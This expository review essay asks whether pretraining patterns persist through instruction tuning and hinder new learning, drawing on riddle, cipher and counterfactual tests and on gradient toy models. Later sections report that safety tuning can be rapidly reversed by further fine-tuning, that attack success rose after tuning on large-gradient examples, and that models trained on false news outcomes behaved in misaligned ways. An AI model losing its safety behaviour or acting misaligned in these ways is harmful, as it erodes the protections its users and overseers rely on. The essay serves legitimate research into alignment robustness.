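# Do patterns learned in pretraining survive instruction tuning, and do they hinder learning related concepts?

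## What persists, what impedes, and how either is measured

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining, and then on much smaller sets of examples that teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. During pretraining, the network picks up whatever helps it predict the next word, including grammar and facts but also word frequencies, stock answers and common beliefs. Researchers ask whether these early patterns are still present after the later training, and whether they make it harder for the model to learn something related but more formal, or something that contradicts them.

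Altered riddles show behaviour that raises both questions. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the solution is that Friday is his horse. If the last word is changed to Monday, the riddle needs no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made thirty such pairs and gave each item ten times to nine models, with extended reasoning switched off. The models answered 84.9% of the originals correctly but only 50.7% of the altered versions, and in nine out of ten errors on the altered versions they had looked for a trick that was no longer there. By contrast, a hundred adults scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar drop for eleven models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles.

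Memory explains part of this. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked for the rest word for word. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and to fail the altered version. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost verbatim, and Opus solved only 34.6% of the altered versions while Gemini solved 86.0%. A model can evidently memorize a riddle and still answer the altered version correctly. People make related mistakes. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares a model's failure on another altered riddle with the Moses illusion, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took into the ark answer "two", although the ark was Noah's.

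Nobody in these studies trained a model on the altered riddles, so the results bear on persistence but don't show whether the old answer would slow a model in learning the new one.

### From predicting text to following instructions

Pretraining starts from random parameters. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that did come next. For a passage of T tokens, training lowers the average:

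L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gives that token a probability of 0.01. The formula doesn't take into account whether the text is true. If most pages that contain the cowboy's question go on to mention the horse, giving the horse a high probability lowers the loss. This stage produces the base model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that base models are generally not yet suited to practical applications. Everything developers do to the model afterwards is called post-training.

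Instruction tuning usually uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but on different text. The model trains on instructions paired with good responses and learns to imitate the responses. Qualities such as tone and harmlessness are hard to capture in a single correct response, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, so in preference training annotators compare several outputs instead. Developers can fit a reward model to those comparisons and optimise the language model against it, or use a method such as direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model.

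In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often do the scoring. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2's developers chose this approach to avoid a reward model whose noise might dominate the training signal. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open family of models trained with supervised tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts.

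A finished model has usually been through several of these stages, and riddles may occur in the tuning data as well as the pretraining data. Testing only the finished model therefore cannot show which stage a pattern came from.

### Regularities of several kinds

A pretraining regularity is any pattern, shortcut or default belief that a model learned because it helped predict text. Many regularities are correct, and most are useful.

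Some of the patterns that persist are frequency effects, meaning that the model does better with wordings and symbols that were common in its training text. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, asked models to pick out the negation of a logical formula. On the most deeply nested formulas, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% when the names in the formula were single letters, as in a textbook, and 62% when they were random strings of twenty characters. Long strings are also harder to copy accurately, so rarity may account for only part of the gap.

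Reasoning shortcuts, or heuristics, give the right answer in common cases and the wrong one in some uncommon cases. For example, looking for a trick in anything that resembles a riddle works well on the internet, where most such questions contain one. Default factual beliefs are simpler, such as the belief that metals melt when heated. The last kind is linguistic and conceptual structure, such as the grammar of French or the relation between a species and its genus, and it would be odd to want tuning to remove any of this. Because the kinds differ so much, a finding about one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model might lose a stock answer after a handful of examples but keep its French grammar through any amount of tuning on other things.

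### Four fates after tuning

Tuning can erase a regularity, suppress it, confine it to some contexts, or reuse it as part of something new.

Erasure and suppression look the same under ordinary prompts because the model stops producing the pattern in both cases. Relearning can distinguish them. A model that has only suppressed the pattern should regain it quickly, while one that has lost it should need about as much training as a comparable model that never had it. Psychologists call this reduction in relearning time "savings". *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies the test to speech models that had learned one language and then lost it while learning another. It counts the training steps needed to reach a set accuracy in the first language, and finds that these models need fewer than models that never learned it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined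 tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) had already described fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over intact capabilities, because a few steps of further training on a relevant task revived them.

The two outcomes may also be stages of one process. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, then continued training on text that used only half of them. The models soon almost stopped producing the deleted expansions. But deleted and retained expansions of the same symbol continued to produce nearly identical activations for orders of magnitude more training steps. Luo and colleagues attribute the eventual loss of this similarity to accumulated noise in the weight updates, because it happened just as soon when they prevented training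 from suppressing the deleted expansions any further.

They saw the same order of events in a model that they pretrained on English and French and then tuned only on English. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French began to decay only after about that step. If French text returned to the training data before the decay began, the model recovered the language at once; after that, relearning was markedly worse. These networks were small, and the tuning only narrowed the data. Two larger models for writing code showed the same delay between losing an output and losing its representations only in limited cases. It is still unknown how far ordinary instruction tuning takes a commercial model through this sequence.

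Relearning is the most direct sign of suppression, but there are others. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a model twenty invented facts one after another. In 54 cases the model failed every question about an earlier fact, but a sentence stating that fact kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. They acknowledge that they did not show the facts to be recoverable. Because the model learned these facts in fine-tuning, the experiment shows how forgetting can work but not what happens to anything learned in pretraining.

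Changing the prompt is enough to bring back a pattern confined to some contexts, without retraining. In the artificial grammar, models that no longer produced the deleted expansions could still process them and correctly predict what should follow. O'Neill and colleagues also review earlier work in which lost behaviour returned when prompts moved further from the tuning data, or even when the experimenters added a meaningless suffix. Whether a pattern counts as suppressed or as confined to some contexts therefore depends partly on how hard people have searched for a prompt that brings it back.

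Showing reuse requires different evidence, namely something inside the base model that drives a behaviour only the tuned model has. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning (often with the word "Wait") and tries another. They took the base model's average activations shortly before such moments in written-out reasoning and subtracted its average over the whole reasoning. Adding the resulting direction to the reasoning-tuned model's activations made that model backtrack more, but adding it to the base model's activations did not have this effect. They studied only one tuned model, and the direction was often active when no backtracking followed, so it can be only part of the mechanism. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026)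 instead emphasises change, concluding from models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that reasoning tuning reorganises their internal dynamics globally. Tuning could both keep old components and arrange them differently.

### Four measures of hindrance

Persistence and hindrance can each occur without the other. An old pattern can survive and help the model learn, which is called transfer. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tuned models on pairs of medical terms and their catalogue codes, and found that the best predictor of rapid learning was information that the pretrained model already held but did not reliably produce. Learning can also be hindered without any particular old pattern causing it, because long training may reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to learn new material at a normal rate.

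Researchers asked whether existing ideas hinder learning in schoolchildren before they asked the same about language models. Children come to physics lessons with their own ideas about how things move. Memory research distinguishes two kinds of interference, which *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) illustrates with languages. In proactive interference, knowing Italian makes it harder to speak French, and in retroactive interference, learning French makes Italian harder to recall. Researchers can look for interference in a language model in four places.

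One measure, **steps to a criterion**, is the number of training steps a model needs to reach a chosen accuracy. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) used this measure on image networks and found that interference between the first two tasks nearly vanished when they concerned different properties, such as colour and shape. Interference therefore appears to depend on overlap between tasks, at least at the start of a sequence.

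**Final accuracy.** Models may never learn some material, however long they are trained. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned models to reason from premises in the prompt. Accuracy reached about 90% when the premises added information, but stayed near the 50% baseline when they contradicted the model's stored knowledge.

After instruction tuning, a model may give the new answer to prompts in the format used for tuning but the old answer to prompts in other formats. If rewording a question brings back the old answer, this points to competition between the old pattern and the new one. A random mistake shows only that the new learning was fragile.

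**Damage to other knowledge.** Learning the conflicting material may damage a model's other knowledge. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) taught models 2,000 facts, then 1,000 more, then 1,000 updates that contradicted the second set. The updates badly damaged the models' knowledge of the unrelated first set. The contradicted facts again came from the experiment, not from pretraining. The damage can also extend to behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports misaligned behaviour in models after training on false outcomes of recent news events.

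These measures can disagree. A model could reach the criterion in the expected amount of training but revert to the pretrained pattern when the wording is unfamiliar, so finding no hindrance on one measure does not rule it out.

### The control condition

All four measures mislead without a control, because new material is slow to learn and damages earlier knowledge even when it contradicts nothing. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), tuning on new, unrelated individuals quickly damaged what a model had learned about earlier ones, while the model learned the new facts slowly. An experiment that teaches only contradictions would show the same slowness and damage, which researchers might attribute to conflict.

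A test of whether pretrained patterns hinder learning has to compare material that conflicts with those patterns to material that is equally new to the model but doesn't conflict with anything it has learned. One invented fact in the study by O'Neill and colleagues is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A suitable control would be another invented metal that melts when heated past some equally arbitrary temperature. Both metals would be new to the model, but only Zorvathine contradicts what it learned about metals.

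The form of the training examples has to match too. O'Neill and colleagues found that retention of an earlier fact rose by 37.6 percentage points when they taught the later facts through varied examples instead of one repeated sentence. A difference that large could easily hide an effect of conflict or be mistaken for one. Whether a fact is new also needs to be checked in the model itself, since a model learns facts faster when it has already partly learned them. *Knowingly Wrong* keeps the subject constant by pairing each false outcome with the true one, but the model already favoured the true outcome before training, so it was not new.

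Malek and colleagues built a counterpart for finished models, which are no longer learning. They made well-known puzzles trivial by changing a detail, then rewrote the trivial versions in unfamiliar terms, so that chameleons changing colour became football fans changing teams. All nine models they tested did better on the rewritten versions; Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 53% to 70%. The models could often do the reasoning, but the familiar wording interfered with it.

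### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical analysis of gradient training predicts which patterns a network learns first and how much a short period of tuning is likely to change it. Tests of finished models show whether they still give a familiar answer where it is wrong, but not which stage of training produced that answer. To identify the cause, researchers have to train models themselves, holding pretraining fixed while they vary the tuning, or the reverse. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations, can detect patterns that no longer show in its outputs, and swapping activations between a base model and its tuned version tests whether those patterns still affect behavior. The most direct way to measure hindrance is to try to teach a model claims that contradict what it learned, and teaching it related concepts can also reveal transfer. Varying the length and order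 of earlier training helps separate the effect of a particular pattern from a general loss of plasticity. Studies of people after years of schooling allow comparison with a very different kind of learner.

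## What the mathematics of gradient training predicts

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a pretrained model strongly favours the familiar, wrong one over the unfamiliar, correct one. How long tuning takes to reverse this preference depends on the kind of tuning. A toy model with one adjustable number is enough to show why.

### Reversing a confident error

If we call this number z, the probability of the correct answer is p = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). z is a logit, the logarithm of the odds of the correct answer. It is 0 when the two answers are equally likely and about −6.9 when p = 0.001, where the odds are 999 to 1 in favor of the familiar answer.

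Supervised tuning lowers the cross-entropy loss, −log p. The slope of that loss with respect to z is −(1 − p), and gradient descent moves z against the slope. With very small steps this becomes

dz/dt = 1 − p = 1/(1 + e^z)

where t counts training steps multiplied by the learning rate. Rearranging gives dt = (1 + e^z) dz, so the time between two values of z is the change in z + e^z. A model that starts at p = 0.5 needs 10.2 units to reach p = 0.9. One that starts at p = 0.001 needs 18.1, about 1.8 times as long.

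Now replace the written-out answer with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is simply p, and policy-gradient reinforcement learning climbs its slope:

dz/dt = p(1 − p) = e^z/(1 + e^z)²

Elapsed time is now the change in 2z + e^z − e^(−z). Training from the same two starting points takes 13.3 and about 1,026 units, so the confidently wrong model needs about 77 times as long. About 905 of its units are needed to raise p from 0.001 to 0.01.

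The supervised slope at p = 0.001 is 0.999, almost its maximum, because the training text supplies an answer to which the model gave a very low probability. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the correct answer itself before training can reward it, and it does so on average once in a thousand attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the general relation that the gradient of log p equals the gradient of p divided by p. At p = 0.001, the supervised gradient is therefore a thousand times as large as the reinforcement learning gradient.

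Some reinforcement learning algorithms are faster. Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular algorithms follow the gradients of different increasing functions of p. For REINFORCE, the function is p. For rejection sampling, which trains the model on its own correct answers, it is close to log p. For GRPO, a common choice for reasoning models, it is approximately the arcsine of √p. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and divides their rewards by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the toy model, an idealised GRPO gives dz/dt = √(p(1 − p)).

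| Starting probability | Cross-entropy | GRPO (idealised) | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.2 | 5.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.001 | 18.1 | 68.5 | 1,026 |
| 0.000001 | 25.0 | 2,005 | 1,000,040 |

The table gives the time to reach p = 0.9. Each method scales its steps differently, so times can be compared within a column but not across columns. The time grows with the logarithm of the odds under cross-entropy and in proportion to the odds under REINFORCE. The GRPO column also understates the time, because a group with identical rewards produces no update, and at p = 0.001 about 98% of groups of sixteen answers contain no correct one.

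An experiment in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* supports this difference by training an image classifier on ImageNet with either cross-entropy or a 0/1 reward for the right label. Cross-entropy improved the classifier steadily, while REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from its low starting accuracy, even with very many samples per image. A modified method that divides by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts came close to cross-entropy once it had enough samples. The classifier had not already been trained toward a particular wrong answer, so the experiment tests learning when success is rare, not when new training conflicts with earlier learning.

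*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a related result for language models. If a model's answers to a prompt all earn nearly the same reward, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero, even if that reward is low. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale updates, would overcome this problem in the toy model because it has only one question. But they don't help with a hard prompt in a mixed batch, because its contribution to the update is still negligible compared with those of the other prompts.

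### What the toy model leaves out

A real network shares its weights across questions, so learning one answer can raise the probability of a related one, which would shorten these times, or interfere with learning it. Training sets also mix easy and hard examples, and a model that learns the easy ones first may start on the hard ones with better odds of answering correctly. The toy model also ignores any loss of plasticity.

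Developers can also help a model find correct answers, for example with hints or worked solutions. In a maze-solving experiment, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* used a short supervised phase so that the model sometimes succeeded before reinforcement learning began. Davis and Recht point out that these reinforcement learning algorithms cannot progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

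It is easy to read the toy model as showing that contradiction makes learning slow, but its equations contain no penalty for contradiction. To see this, give every possible answer its own logit. Under cross-entropy, the log-odds of the correct answer then rise at the rate

(1 − p)(1 + Σ qⱼ²)

where qⱼ is wrong answer j's share of the probability that the wrong answers hold together. If one familiar answer holds all of it, the sum is 1. If thousands of wrong answers hold equal shares, the sum is almost 0. The log-odds therefore rise about twice as fast against a single strong rival, because each step lowers the rival as well as raising the correct answer. The same factor appears under REINFORCE.

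So the delay comes from the low starting probability. If two facts start at the same probability, a fact that contradicts an answer the model gives high probability should take no longer to learn than a fact for which the model gives no answer high probability. If an experiment with the matched controls needed to test for hindrance found that the contradicting fact took longer, the cause would be shared weights or something else the toy model leaves out.

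### What a penalty on divergence preserves

The destination matters as well as the speed. Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to a reference model. The penalty is a multiple β of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If π(y) is the tuned model's probability for answer y and π_ref(y) the reference model's, training maximises

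Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

where r(y) is the reward. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to every π(y) must equal the same constant λ:

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β = λ

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing the expression for the correct answer c by the one for the familiar answer f, and taking logarithms, gives

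log[π(c)/π(f)] = log[π_ref(c)/π_ref(f)] + (r(c) − r(f))/β

When the base model is the reference, the tuned model's optimal log-odds are the base model's log-odds plus the reward advantage divided by β. If the base model favours the familiar answer by 999 to 1 and β is 0.1, the correct answer needs a reward advantage of 0.1 × log 999, or 0.69, to become equally likely. An advantage of 1 raises its probability to 96%. If β is 0.2, the same advantage raises it to only 13%, and further training will not help because 13% is the optimum. If the base model's odds are a million to one and β is 0.1, the correct answer needs an advantage of 1.38 to become equally likely, but a 0/1 reward can provide at most 1.

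Under the formula, answers that earn equal rewards keep exactly the same relative odds they had in the reference model. A preference for common wordings, for instance, would survive any amount of this training if the reward depended only on the final result, but the formula doesn't imply that this preference would hinder learning related concepts.

In practice, the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model that reinforcement learning starts from, so the base model's log-odds carry over only to the extent that they survived instruction tuning. If developers drop the penalty, the only optimum is the one Davis and Recht describe for all their algorithms, which puts all the probability on correct answers. A flexible enough model would eventually reach it from any starting point that gives correct answers some probability.

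### The elasticity argument

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) used data compression to derive a reason why fine-tuning would remain a thin layer over old capabilities, as some researchers regard it. They claim that models are elastic, meaning that they resist being tuned away from the pretrained distribution and rebound towards it when further training disturbs them. The rebound would be a sign that pretrained patterns persist after tuning, and the resistance would be one way they hinder new learning.

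The derivation starts from the fact that a good predictor is also a good compressor. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token that the model gives probability p, so a lower loss on a dataset means a shorter encoding of it. Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree of binary tokens and assume that a larger model captures the tree to a greater depth. When one model compresses several datasets, the probabilities in the combined tree are averages of the datasets' probabilities, weighted by dataset size. Ji and colleagues also assume that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities at the ends of the branches follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution in each.

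They then consider a large dataset D₁, which represents pretraining, and a much smaller D₂, which represents alignment (tuning a model to behave as people intend). They add a still smaller disturbance, D₃. As D₃ grows, the compression of D₂ changes faster than that of D₁ by a factor on the order of |D₁|/|D₂|. If there is ten thousand times as much pretraining text as alignment text, the compression of the alignment text should change on the order of ten thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring.

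The theorem has a serious gap because it describes a model fitted to all three datasets pooled, whereas developers train on them in sequence. Once pretraining ends, its text produces no more gradients. The next update depends on the current weights and the current data, not on how much text produced those weights. Pretraining may well leave weights that are hard to move, but this does not follow from the theorem.

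Ji and colleagues also use a sign inconsistently. They define a normalised compression rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a rise should mean shorter encodings, but they interpret it as worse compression. They name the Pareto assumption as the main theoretical limitation. The case for elasticity therefore rests mostly on the experiments.

### Is it easier to train back than forward?

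To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets: Alpaca for instruction following, TruthfulQA for truthful answers and BeaverTails for safety. They divided each dataset into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after training on each. Every checkpoint answered held-out prompts. They trained earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' answers (forward) and later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' answers (back), and compared the training losses.

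Training back to an earlier checkpoint gave a lower loss than training forward to a later one in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.167 going from the third checkpoint to the first and 0.235 going from the first to the third. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for the same model on TruthfulQA.

A consistent direction across 27 comparisons is unlikely to be chance, but it has a simpler explanation than a pull towards pretraining. The third checkpoint has trained on all the data that shaped the first checkpoint's answers, plus other data that makes up two thirds of its total. Training the third checkpoint to give the first's answers therefore repeats earlier material, while training the first to give the third's answers mostly introduces new material. We would expect the same asymmetry in a network that retained the effects of its earlier tuning,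 even without any pull towards pretraining.

The targets differ too. Even a model that imitates another perfectly has a loss equal to the entropy of the other model's answers, which is lower for shorter or more repetitive text. If early checkpoints write more predictable answers, training on those answers gives a lower loss whichever model is trained. Subtracting the entropy would remove this difference, and counting the training steps needed to reach a fixed level of agreement would measure ease of learning more directly. None of the 27 comparisons trained a model towards the base model's own answers.

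The rebound experiments come closer to testing the claim. Ji and colleagues tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews in one task, safe replies in the other), and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative examples. Models trained on more positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The scores dropped steeply at first, then levelled off.

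The one-logit model cannot produce this overtaking. In it, a model that starts ahead has to pass through every position that the one behind later takes, so it never falls below the other. Similarly, a stretched spring without inertia returns faster from further out but doesn't overtake one stretched less. Some other difference between the models must matter, and a pull towards pretraining is only one candidate. Another is that ten thousand favourable film reviews also teach a model to write film reviews, so when unfavourable reviews follow, it only has to change the verdict.

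Ji and colleagues repeated the film-review test with negative examples first and positive ones second, and still found rebound. So rebound doesn't depend on training on positive examples first, but in either order the model learns the genre of the second set from the first. They also found rebound with direct preference optimisation, and in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Their most specific evidence is that rebound grew with model size, across Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining, across TinyLlama checkpoints from 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. A pull from pretraining should produce this pattern, but it may also arise because larger or longer-trained models learn any new data faster. Separating the two explanations requires measuring how fast each model learns material unrelated to the reversal.

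### Later work on elasticity

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use the gradient updates to derive a different account. They track S, the probability that a model's response counts as aligned, and split the change in S during supervised tuning into a driving force from the training data and a rebound force from the model's current outputs. The rebound force grows as those outputs concentrate on fewer responses.

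Their simplest case, in which updating one token does not affect others, can be applied to the question with two answers. The driving force towards the correct answer is 1 and the rebound force is 1 − 2p. These add up to 2(1 − p), which is the rate at which the log-odds rise in the toy model when each answer has its own logit. The rebound force is zero at p = 0.5, regardless of where pretraining left the model, and at p = 0.001 it helps the correct answer. So in this account, rebound does not require a pull towards pretraining.

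The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B base models after a short warm-up on Alpaca. Training on unsafe examples quickly reversed earlier safety training, and training on benign examples reversed misalignment just as quickly. To vary how narrow the safety training was, Huang and colleagues trained models to respond to harmful requests with one fixed refusal, ten fixed refusals, ordinary safe replies, or those replies rewritten in ten styles. Models that started out equally safe lost their safety faster if their safety training had been narrower.

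This also happened when the second stage used Alpaca instructions, which have nothing to do with safety. Training on unrelated data is a better test of a pull toward pretraining than training in the opposite direction, which would move any model. But these models had already trained on Alpaca during the warm-up, so the second stage may have returned them to their warm-up state rather than their pretrained state.

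Huang and colleagues then compared models that had received different amounts of safety training before returning to their original safety level. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token of the safe responses was −1.376 in the base model, −1.152 after 128 steps of safety training and its reversal, and −1.041 after 1,024 steps and reversal. The longer the earlier safety training, the faster the model relearned it. Huang and colleagues consider this compatible with elasticity, but a pull towards pretraining cannot by itself explain why more tuning leaves a larger trace. In their mathematics, they assume that the way updates spread between examples stays fairly stable. They do not claim this for pretraining, so the mathematics describes the persistence of tuning better than that of pretrained patterns.

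Another extension concerns which training examples cause the drift. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tuned two instruction-tuned models on 3,000 harmless examples from a set of 15,000. Attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded 2.1% of the time before tuning, 18.4% after tuning on the examples with the largest gradients, and 5.8% after tuning on examples with gradients near the median. The large-gradient examples also left the model closer to the pretrained distribution (a KL divergence of 0.14 against 0.18) and further from the aligned one (0.25 against 0.17).

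Bach and colleagues take this as evidence of elastic reversion, though they call their analysis of the gradients' direction preliminary. They also report that the large-gradient examples were mostly questions with very short answers, where a talkative assistant's output differs sharply from the target. Training on terse answers could make a model resemble its base version in style even without elastic reversion. For the question of hindrance, gradient size matters more than direction. The supervised gradient in the toy model is 1 − p, so answers to which a model assigns low probability produce the largest updates, and these updates can damage other behaviour that depends on the same weights.

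### Predictions that experiments can check

- Under supervised tuning, a strong wrong belief should delay learning only moderately, with the delay growing as the logarithm of the odds. Under reinforcement learning without demonstrations or hints, the delay should grow much faster, and some answers may never be learned.
- At equal starting probabilities, material that contradicts pretraining should take no longer to learn than material that is merely new. It may still do more damage elsewhere, if it begins with larger gradients.
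- After reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, preferences to which the reward is indifferent should survive in the proportions of the reference model. Those that the reward opposes should survive more strongly as β rises.
- If elasticity is a pull towards pretraining, the destination should depend on what a model was pretrained on. Researchers could pretrain two models with opposite defaults, tune them until they behave alike, and then train both on the same unrelated text. A pull towards pretraining would send each back to its own default. If only the narrowness of the tuning matters, both should lose the tuned behaviour at a similar rate, without each drifting back to its own default.

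## How finished models behave when a familiar pattern gives the wrong answer

Researchers can test a finished model for pretrained habits without seeing its weights or training data. They take a task where the usual answer is right, change one detail so that the usual answer is wrong, and try to keep the two versions equally difficult. If the model does worse on the changed version, its success on the original depended partly on familiarity. Repeatedly giving the usual answer suggests habit rather than careless reasoning, which would produce many different errors. Because the model isn't trained during the test, the results can help show whether pretrained patterns persist, but not whether they hinder learning related concepts.

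### A cipher worked by hand

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers online. To decode "Fgnl urer!", you count back 13 places from each letter, continuing from Z after reaching A. F becomes S, g becomes t, n becomes a and l becomes y. The full message is "Stay here!"

With a shift of 12, the same message is "Efmk tqdq!", and decoding it means counting back 12 places. A model that counted back the more familiar 13 places would get every letter wrong by one and write "Rszx gdqd!" The shift of 12 is only slightly harder to decode, because counting in the wrong direction gives nonsense. With a shift of 13, both directions give the same result because the alphabet has 26 letters.

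McCoy, Yao and colleagues used this pair and ten other kinds of task in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024; first released as the 2023 preprint *Embers of Autoregression*). GPT-4 did well on shifts of 13 but poorly on shifts of 12, which are over 100 times rarer in internet text. It correctly translated 42% of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into a rare variant.

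Accuracy also depends on the probability of the answer, even when a task has only one correct answer. GPT-4 reversed a scrambled list of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was an unlikely one. The probability of the input had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, it scored 21% on likely sentences and 11% on unlikely ones.

McCoy and colleagues predicted these effects from Bayes' rule, which for a model choosing an output gives

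P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The last factor is the probability of the output as text, regardless of the question. It has no influence on a perfect decoder, for which P(input | output) is zero for every output except the right one, but it can determine an imperfect decoder's answer.

Suppose the message is "Fgnl uner!", which decodes to "Stay hare!", and the model's reading of the letters favours "hare" over "here" by 9 to 1. If "here" is 100 times as likely as "hare" to follow "Stay", the combined odds are 100 to 9 in favour of "here", and the model probably gets the word wrong. If the model becomes better at decoding, so that its reading of the letters favours "hare" by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds become 10 to 1 in favour of "hare". The model now usually answers correctly, but its preference for "here" is as strong as before, so a correct answer doesn't show that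 the old pattern is gone.

GPT-4 is a finished model, so its sensitivity to probability remained after whatever tuning OpenAI gave it. But McCoy and colleagues did not study the effect of instruction tuning. They assumed that next-word prediction shapes a model more than instruction tuning does because it makes up far more of the training.

### After training for reasoning

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems step by step before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a preview version of o1 some of the same tasks. It did much better than earlier models on many of them, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. On shift ciphers, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

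The effect of task frequency had mostly disappeared in o1. Earlier models were much better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, while o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Scores this high leave little room for a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter i, o1 sorted them substantially more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded less probable messages more accurately when their letters had been shifted by 13 places in the alphabet than when they had been shifted by 12.

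OpenAI hides o1's reasoning but reports how many tokens it contains. o1 used far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, although its accuracy was almost the same. It also used far more for ciphers that shift letters by 12 than for ciphers that shift them by 13. The counts were nearly equal for the other three pairs of common and rare tasks. The acronym result is weaker evidence than the cipher result, because finding a word's second letter may take an extra step however common the task is. In all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer, o1 used more tokens when the answer was improbable.

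These results fit the hare example. Longer reasoning gives a model stronger evidence for the right answer, which can outweigh its preference for probable text without removing it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the preference could affect o1 both when it writes its reasoning and when it chooses between lines of reasoning. They had no version of o1 from before its reinforcement learning, so they could not measure how much that training had reduced the preference.

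### Changing one rule

Researchers can also make the usual answer wrong by changing a rule and telling the model about the change. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 35 = 62, but in base 9 the answer is 63. Adding 7 and 5 gives twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. A model that has learned addition as a general procedure needs only to carry at nine instead of ten, while one that relies on familiar sums will answer 62.

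In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built eleven tasks of this kind, which they called counterfactual. In one, the model had to write or run programs in an invented version of Python that numbered list items from one instead of zero. In another, it judged whether chess openings would be legal if the knights and bishops swapped starting positions. Others involved retuned guitars, English with a different word order, and logical arguments from premises that contradict common sense.

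A model could fail such a task because it misunderstood the instructions. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added a much simpler question that also depended on the new rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given number, because a model that understands the base will say that 10 follows 8.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9, but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. So the models had learned something general about each task and something specific to its usual form. Wu and colleagues were not trying to find tasks missing from the training data, and people do write about base 9. The results show that practice with the usual rule did not transfer fully to a different one.

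### A test that models learned to pass

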